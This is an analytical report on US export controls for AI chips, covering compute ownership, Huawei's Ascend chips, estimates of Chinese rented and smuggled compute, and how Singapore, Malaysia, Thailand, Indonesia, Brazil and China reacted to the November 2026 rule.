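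The Southeast Asian survey avoids part of the problem by asking informed people, but only 21.1% of its respondents worked in government, while 42.9% worked in the private sector. A more direct test would ask trade and customs officials in places such as Jakarta, Nairobi and Riyadh to choose between hypothetical access agreements, which could vary in the number of chips, prior consultation, the treatment of neighbouring states and the notice required before withdrawal. Their choices would help to show how much they value being consulted compared with receiving more chips. Even so, the officials would be choosing without facing the consequences of a real agreement, which takes inspectors to enforce and may lose the country business with China.

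## Data on computing power, alternative suppliers and diversion

A government in Jakarta or Nairobi can more easily refuse an access agreement if it has good alternatives, which depend on how many chips exist, who runs them and who else sells them. Data on these also give an idea of how much the coalition needs third countries. Nearly all the figures are estimates, and several come from American organisations that favour tighter controls. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

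### Who owns and operates the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI based these figures on chips acquired by major buyers, so it probably misses some smaller owners. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and about 2 in Latin America. These numbers measure electric power, regardless of which chips the data centres contain.

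A data centre's location doesn't determine who runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to identify the operators of 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched country by country with an AI-assisted search engine, checked the results by hand and stopped in the third quarter of 2024. Because few projects publish their chip counts, they used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

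| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The US government could therefore have some legal authority over much of the compute outside its borders. Using a separate estimate that 54% of world capacity is in the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate that this authority could reach about 76% of the world total (54% at home, plus 48% of the remaining 46%). This counts every project without an identified operator as non-American. If American firms ran about 75% of those projects, as they do of projects with known operators, the total would be nearer 89%. But the dataset covers China poorly,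 and American operators are unlikely there, so 76% could be too high. The sample also includes planned projects, and 12% of all projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks.

American and Chinese companies rarely operate in the same country. By value, American companies accounted for all identified American or Chinese operation in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did in eight. Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. But using a Chinese operator, or one from neither power, doesn't remove the need for American technology. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip, used American designs.

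### Hosting chips and controlling them

A state can regulate both what happens on its territory and what its companies do abroad. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya would therefore be subject to both Kenyan and US regulation. Kenya could send inspectors, cut the power or prosecute the staff, while the United States could order Microsoft to hand over records or turn away a customer. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim gives a government control only if the government can enforce it and the company cooperates.

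Oracle showed in November 2026 how this can work without a court order. The company has a site in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

Many governments are trying to escape this position by funding their own AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, meaning government-backed projects with national strategic aims and substantial public money. The index listed 139 projects when it was launched in April 2026. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports 184 by the middle of the year, in 67 countries and the European Union. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, also from CNAS, reports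 that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those that do involve an American company. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre merely moves a country's exposure from American cloud companies to other American suppliers.

That is true of the supply of new chips, but a government that owns and runs its chips can keep using them after a cut-off. In the participation condition, ownership therefore reduces L, the loss from withdrawal, but has little effect on p, the probability of withdrawal.

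The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in August. This might reflect a move towards independence, or some projects may have foreign suppliers they haven't named. The University of Cape Town's new computing centre, for example, has not disclosed its type of chip. The index also combines announced and actual spending, and ten countries account for about 90% of the total. Most governments on the list are starting small and will be buying from foreign suppliers for years.

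### Huawei as another supplier

Huawei is the main Chinese maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares Huawei's plans with Nvidia's products. Speeds below are in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) for calculations on 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Release | Calculating speed | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
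|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100. The table makes it look like a quarter of an H200, even though the H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100. This is probably because the table's figure of 4 for the H200 assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. Without that shortcut, the figure would be about 2. Huawei is years behind by either measure, and Epoch AI expects it to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

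The second column of speeds shows that the 950DT is close to the H200 in how fast it reads its memory. When running a finished model, this often matters more than how fast the chip calculates. Consistent with this, The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic ones to run their models. A ministry could therefore run its chatbot on Ascend chips, though it would need more chips and more electricity than with Nvidia's.

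Huawei may have few chips to spare for buyers abroad. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and ruled out a full international expansion for now. He said Huawei sells limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them. The same month another rotating chairman, Wang Tao, spoke of offering the world "a new option", while Huawei was raising the price of the 950DT by 60%. The company has explored sales in Egypt and Malaysia. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that in June the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business told the South China Morning Post that it was studying whether to use Ascend chips in the region, but gave no timeline.

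Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In the coercion model of Clayton and colleagues, a rival begins to weaken a hegemon once it holds perhaps a tenth of foreign supply. If Huawei exported everything it made, it would supply roughly 4% of the two companies' combined output, and a cut-off by the coalition would multiply the effective price of chips by about 26. If it exported a tenth of its output, the multiple would be about 250. These figures are not forecasts, because the elasticity used to calculate them is illustrative. On these figures, though, Huawei is well short of the share at which the coalition would have to bargain differently with everyone.

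Small buyers are in a better position than that average implies. A government cluster equal to 1,000 H100s would take about 2,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, so a dozen such government orders would equal 15% of that one domestic order. Huawei could fill them if Beijing thought the diplomatic ties were worth it, but it could not equip a country whose data centres hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The transit and rental hubs, whose cooperation matters most to the controls, therefore have the weakest alternative, at least for their transit and rental business.

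### Downloadable models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a much stronger alternative than Chinese chips. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were comparable to closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026).

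Governments have been slower than programmers to adopt Chinese models. Of 25 sovereign model projects that disclose what they built on, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Projects in six countries, including Egypt, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, use Chinese models. About 40% of model projects now start from scratch, which CNAS attributes to fear that foreign providers will cut off access.

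Suppliers can't withdraw a model that has already been downloaded, but running it takes chips. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, they fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and answering queries takes additional memory. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one H200, and about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch are smaller than that. Training a model independently doesn't end dependence on the coalition either. South Korea's A.X K1, which its developers intended to reduce reliance on foreign models, was trained for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s.

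Future versions of free Chinese models are less certain than the ones already on a government's servers. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who expected the company's interval between major releases to grow from about six months to over a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Much of that compute is in Southeast Asia. A government there that helps shut out Chinese developers also slows the improvement of the free models it would fall back on if Washington cut it off.

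### Chinese compute in third countries

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They didn't rent in the United States, Carnegie says, because Washington can collect intelligence more easily there. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that names Singapore and Malaysia as locations, based on people with direct knowledge.

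Estimates of China's total computing power differ. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted the same four sources and forecast their growth. ChinaTalk then built a new model in November.

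| Estimate | Chinese compute, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | More than a third |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million, or 22% |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million, or 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million, implied | About 1.2 million, or a fifth |

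The new model has a much larger total, so the drop from a third to a fifth doesn't mean that Chinese companies rented less. The amounts are closer to each other than the shares are, at roughly a million H100-equivalents. The forecast for 2027 predates the American rule against remote access, so it describes what might have happened without it.

Rented chips also matter more than their one-fifth share suggests, because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the right measure is whether China can concentrate enough compute for one developer to match American capabilities, rather than national totals.

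About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk inferred some of the tenants, and the data may omit sites elsewhere. ChinaTalk also calculates that every ten percentage points of rented compute that the American rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping rentals in a country that hosts half of the rented compute could therefore cause a delay of five or six months.

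Malaysia cannot necessarily win concessions from Washington for all of those months. The operators in Johor need new American chips, so the United States can put pressure on them directly, and it can see a large data centre by satellite. Smuggling gives a host government more bargaining power because its own officials hold the evidence, which is in import declarations and company records.

### Smuggled chips and Singapore's sales

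Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all Chinese compute at that date. Epoch AI used two methods. The first took the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations, discounted that total for error and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese black-market sellers by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

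The weakest step in Epoch AI's estimate is scaling up from known alleged cases to total diversion. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, but allows anything from 10% to 80%, and it based the central guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases: an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and allegations against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. This overlap is only limited corroboration, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figures and Epoch AI took part of its method from this earlier work.

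Trade records provide an independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, though gaps can also have innocent causes, such as different rules for recording goods in transit. C4ADS (2026), which traces illicit trade, thinks its own total is too low because it searched only six months of government records and counted only the chips named in documents.

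Singapore has the most quoted gap between chip sales and local use. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of the chips never enter Singapore, because companies there place the order and the goods go straight to their final destinations. This is ordinary practice for a trading centre, and most of those destinations may be legal, so the gap is not by itself evidence of diversion.

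The gap is better evidence that Singapore can help trace chips than that it is complicit in diverting them. Its customs officers never see most of these chips, but its police and company registry can find out who ordered them, and in 2025 they investigated several firms for suspected false declarations about servers. Without Singapore's help, the coalition would know much less about where the chips from a fifth of Nvidia's sales went.

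### Whether controls speed up the alternative

Huawei's weakness is a reason to expect most states to comply for now, but it is a poor basis for predicting what they will do in 2030, because the controls may be helping Huawei to improve. The company expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 as Chinese customers looked for domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Two smaller makers, Moore Threads and Hygon, are also growing quickly in the market that Nvidia left, according to Cao's *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (2026). Huawei has brought the 960DT forward by several months. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Ascend chips in 2027. That would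 give programmers a reason to improve Huawei's software.

The opposing evidence concerns quantity. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, its computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't easily move to finer circuits without foreign machines. Memory is the tighter limit, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to be about 1% by 2028 if it can use only Chinese memory. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite data to estimate that Huawei's flagship data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one.

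The two sides are partly describing different controls. Bans on selling Nvidia chips to China send customers and money to Huawei, while bans on selling chipmaking machines and memory limit what Huawei can do with that money. Huawei can also grow fast and still fall behind. Under CFR's assumptions, its chip output rises fivefold in two years while its share of computing power more than halves. No one can observe how China would have acted without controls. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and when Washington allowed sales of one Nvidia chip to resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted the imports.

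Growth in Huawei's output helps a third country only if some of the chips leave China. In the short run, the bans on Nvidia sales probably help the coalition by keeping Chinese buyers competing for every Ascend chip. If Washington let more Nvidia chips into China, Huawei might have more to export but less income to improve its products. A large foreign delivery while Chinese customers were still waiting would be an early warning to the coalition that Huawei or Beijing had chosen to gain influence abroad before meeting domestic demand.

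## How governments reacted to the US chip rules of January 2025 and November 2026

Two American chip rules give some idea of how governments respond when the United States openly treats them unequally. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three groups, and even allies protested. The Trump administration dropped it just before companies had to comply. The rule of November 2026 singled out five countries and took effect three days after its release. Their governments have mostly promised to cooperate, though they have had less than three weeks to respond.

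### Three tiers and a larger cap for alignment

The Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but eased that requirement depending on the destination (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The caps below are the White House's figures from January 2025.

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
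|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany | Few limits |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, the UAE, Poland and Israel | About 50,000 advanced chips per country, or about 100,000 for a government that aligned its controls with American ones |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

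Small orders did not count towards a country's cap, and data-centre companies with special authorisation had separate limits.

The doubled cap was an unusually clear offer of chips in return for acceptance, but it only helped countries that wanted more than the ordinary cap of 50,000 chips. Counting its server and cooling, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 50,000 would use about 70 megawatts. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. Chips bought up to the ordinary cap would have used about 2% of that, and chips bought up to the doubled cap about 5%.

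Whether the offer was a benefit depends on the baseline. Before the rule, companies in Singapore could import advanced chips without a licence. If Singapore's government had aligned its controls, the country's limit under the rule would have doubled, but it would still have faced a limit that did not exist a month earlier.

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, while the others, including Poland and Portugal, faced caps. The Commission argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports considerable pushback from American allies and AI companies, which thought the rule could weaken American competitiveness. Poland's resentment at ranking below Germany is weak evidence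 of how Indonesia or Brazil would have acted, because Poland had expected to be treated as an ally.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A few days before that date, BIS told its officials not to enforce it. The official reasons were that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and undermined American diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). We can't tell how much the diplomatic harm from the tiers influenced the decision, because the chip industry also wanted the rule gone and the new administration had little attachment to its predecessor's last-minute work. The decision also ended the offer of a doubled cap before anyone could learn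 which governments would have accepted it.

In the same week, BIS warned about Huawei's Ascend chips. Crowell & Moring read the warning as a worldwide ban on using, selling, financing or servicing three of them. In terms of the participation condition, Washington stopped limiting the value of access (A) and tried to lower the value of the alternative (O).

Governments could also reasonably have concluded that waiting would benefit them. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore during the 18 months without a replacement rule, and that Chinese companies rented compute there.

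### The terms of the November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to sell them anywhere to companies headquartered in China or a few other prohibited countries. The new rule adds five countries and a worldwide control on data centres, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Under the data-centre control, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from the prohibited countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A fairly small cluster of about 750 H100s reaches that limit. South Korea's A.X K1 model was trained on at least 1,024 H200s, which are as fast as H100s, so a data centre that rented that many to a Chinese company would exceed the limit. About 86 of Nvidia's newer R200s, which run at 17.5 petaflops each, would also exceed it.

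A data centre can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that operate as a single pool of compute. The rule also applies to work done through intermediaries, for example when a Singaporean company rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese one. Exporters have to find out who owns and controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew a licence was necessary.

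Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The control does not cover compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if BIS receives certain information about them.

Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. But if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier only has to send BIS monthly reports, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo while a Brazilian competitor waited for its supplier to get a licence for the same chips.

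With this exemption, the rule favours renting chips over owning them. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies from Singapore, expects trouble for "anyone who wants to own their own chips", such as telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects. Customers of American cloud companies should be less affected. However, renting leaves a country more exposed if the supplier withdraws. Access through American companies may also be restricted, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent comments by the president about restricting data centres that they run abroad.

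The UAE has separate terms. Most chip exports there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, and exports to some recipients need no licence. These terms date from July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable country group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) justifies the change by the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

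BIS will consider licence applications for the five countries case by case. It will weigh how effective a country's own export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government can therefore hope that stricter enforcement will make licences easier to get, much as neutral states could under section 5(k) in the 1980s. But BIS has not promised a specific number of chips in return, whereas the Diffusion Rule offered a doubled cap.

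BIS is more specific about its threats. It lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in American export law for countries that tolerate evasion. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face blacklisting or temporary export bans.

Other governments had no formal chance to object before the rule took effect. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the US government.

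### What the governments said, offered and did

| Government | Said | Offered | Did by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | It acts against evasion but does not enforce other countries' controls | To facilitate American checks | Agreed with Washington to work out arrangements for continued access |
| Malaysia | Data centres should comply | To monitor chips if Washington names the importers | Told data centres not to serve blacklisted firms |
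| Thailand | It will act against re-exports | Talks on keeping chips coming | Continued with customs checks announced in May |
| Indonesia | It is non-aligned and uses the chips lawfully | "Technical dialogue" | Began a review; was already drafting a trade-control framework |
| Brazil | The rule requires authorisation but is not a ban | Nothing specific | Set up a task force |
| UAE | No prominent response | Nothing new | Kept its July terms |
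| China | The rule is economic coercion | Talks with Washington | Threatened countermeasures |

Singapore made the most concrete offer. On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using their advanced chips and that it could facilitate checks by American officials, HeadTopics reported. The same day, Singapore's digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access". American officials had already inspected the cloud company Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025.

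Governments willing to enforce the controls can still lack evidence that only Washington holds. A few days before the rule came out, Singaporean authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other firms, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

Malaysia had already begun to tighten its rules in July 2025, when it started requiring permits for American AI chips to leave the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says this followed pressure from Washington. Malaysia did not require a licence to bring chips in, and data centres did not have to say who used them. Industry sources estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity served the Chinese market.

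The Megaspeed scandal, over which Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his job, put this arrangement under pressure. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, since there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he announced the planned disclosure rule for data centres. By 13 November his ministry was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country, and it denied that it had cleared Megaspeed. This all happened before the American rule, although Malaysia was already expecting new controls. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

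After the rule came out, Johari said, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," as quoted in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He accepted the need to comply but showed little sign of sharing the American view of the problem. He said that he had not seen documents showing that any tenant had re-exported chips, and that Malaysia could not simply accuse companies without them.

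Malaysia then went beyond asking companies to obey and helped with enforcement. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, the Malaysian trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The planned disclosure rule would also support the American export controls, because it will cover only chips subject to them, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. Malaysia is in effect writing an American list into its own law, though the wider data-centre bill is not due in parliament until 2027.

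Malaysia may lack the information it needs to enforce the curbs. On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said that he had asked the United States for a list. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* explains that officials wanted the names so that they could monitor whether equipment later left the country. Malaysia does lack these records, though a government that meant to tolerate evasion might make the same request to gain time. Washington could easily test Malaysia's intentions by supplying the names.

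Shortly before the rule came out, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that American policy was unlikely to affect Thailand and that investment from Chinese companies and American chip suppliers would continue, according to UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家：資料中心投資恐延宕*. Afterwards, the vice minister for commerce promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export the chips. In May, Thailand's investment board had already announced joint work with customs against chip smuggling. The board describes its aim as neutrality and policies aligned with both the United States and China, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand Crackdown*. Customs checks suit that aim because they please Washington without requiring Thailand to turn away Chinese investors.

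Indonesia appealed to its sovereignty and non-alignment to argue for continued access to AI chips, not to refuse cooperation. Communications minister Meutya Hafid told The Jakarta Post that Indonesia used the chips in accordance with international law, was a friend of the United States and had consistently positioned itself as "a nonaligned country". She also said the government was willing to discuss the matter.

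Indonesia also has the least to offer in the short run. According to a researcher in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, it is the only one of the four Southeast Asian countries without a dedicated system for controlling strategic trade. The government is drafting a framework to reduce the risk of diversion. Until it finishes, someone who re-exports a server from Indonesia may face no clear legal consequence there.

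Brazil's government reacted calmly, saying that it couldn't yet judge the effect on imports and putting two ministers in charge of a task force. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that the rule had caused no significant concern in the executive, though officials had not ruled out negotiating over it or contesting it. They also thought that American control over the supply of chips gave Washington great influence and left Brazil with poor alternatives.

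China protested the loudest. Its foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but named none and urged talks. Both ministries directed their warnings at Washington and did not threaten the countries that host Chinese companies' compute, so complying has so far done little harm to those countries' relations with Beijing. China could use its investments to change that. It invested about 38 billion ringgit (roughly US$9 billion) in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026.

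### What early cooperation may mean

None of the five governments refused to comply or said it would turn to Huawei. This fits the fairness model of Fehr and Schmidt, in which a weak party accepts unfair terms if refusing would leave the stronger party unharmed. A Brazilian refusal to buy Nvidia chips would hardly affect the United States. Malaysia could do more damage by ignoring the diversion of chips, but it also has more to lose. Data centres and cloud services made up over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was its largest foreign investor.

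The immediate cost of the rule to Malaysia looks tolerable. The bank CIMB estimated that, in a bad case, six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of construction would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Becko and colleagues estimated a much larger cost, 3.4% of GDP, for a general change of Malaysian alignment, but the two figures measure very different things.

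Cooperation did not protect any country's supply at first. Nvidia paused AI server shipments to all four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November cited in The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Singapore, which had offered inspections, had to wait just as Indonesia did. A short pause will probably do no lasting harm, but if it continues, governments will have learned that cooperating gets them no better treatment than their less cooperative neighbours receive.

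By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, far too short a time to tell whether these states accept it. Ministers spoke before BIS had given clear guidance on licences, so they didn't know what compliance would require. Promising to cooperate required almost nothing of them, and anyone who wanted chips in January had a reason to sound helpful. The Megaspeed scandal and the blacklisting also fell within the same few weeks, so we can't separate reactions to the rule from embarrassment over a particular company.

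By the mid-February deadline, Malaysian data centres with large Chinese customers will have to obtain licences, drop the customers, or carry on and risk losing future chips. How the government treats those that carry on should be better evidence of its position than anything Johari said in November. However, the Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that the trade truce between the United States and China is due to expire in January, and the rule could become part of a bargain over its renewal. A government that expects this has a reason to delay expensive enforcement, especially after what happened to the Diffusion Rule.

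### Why these five countries

Washington's case for the countries it selected is strongest in Southeast Asia. Hendrichs notes that most reported cases of chips or compute reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through the region. The concentration of rented compute in Johor and the gap in server trade between Malaysia and China fit this pattern. Reported cases are an imperfect guide because investigators find more where they look harder, but several kinds of evidence point to the same places. The five have joined about 40 other countries that already needed licences.

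Brazil's listing is harder to explain by chip diversion. According to Exame, the United States cited the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business there, but did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. ByteDance also has a large data-centre project under construction in the state of Ceará. These are reasons to expect a future problem, and the worldwide control on data centres would already cover much of it. The economist Igor Lucena sees American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and President Lula's criticism of Washington behind the listing, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*. He may be right, but the timing alone can't establish the motive. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts the security rationale but argues that the listing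 signals distrust and makes Brazil's infrastructure choices depend on a foreign power.

Brazilian businesses complain most about the exemption for American companies. ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology firms, says the exemption could make competition unequal. The US government can reply that it has more legal power over American companies than Brazilian ones, and that American companies are still subject to the control on Chinese customers. These points justify some difference in treatment. But chips can be smuggled through American companies too, as the charges against three people linked to the Californian server maker Supermicro suggest. A Brazilian company with good records and no Chinese customers still has to wait for a licence that its American competitor doesn't need.

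The approved sales to China are more awkward for Washington. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. That is close to the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad. However, the number of chips delivered may be much smaller than the number approved, since Beijing has restricted imports of American chips before.

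One defence of this is that a licence lets American officials choose the buyer and the model of chip, and the January policy requires customer screening and independent testing in the United States. A smuggled chip comes with none of these safeguards and may well be more advanced. On this view, the controls are meant to let Washington decide which chips China gets, as well as to limit how many. The position is coherent, but a Malaysian minister would struggle to explain it to a data-centre operator that has just lost a Chinese tenant. The approvals look reckless if denying compute to Chinese companies is vital to security, and if it isn't, Malaysian companies are bearing costs so that Washington can control the sales.

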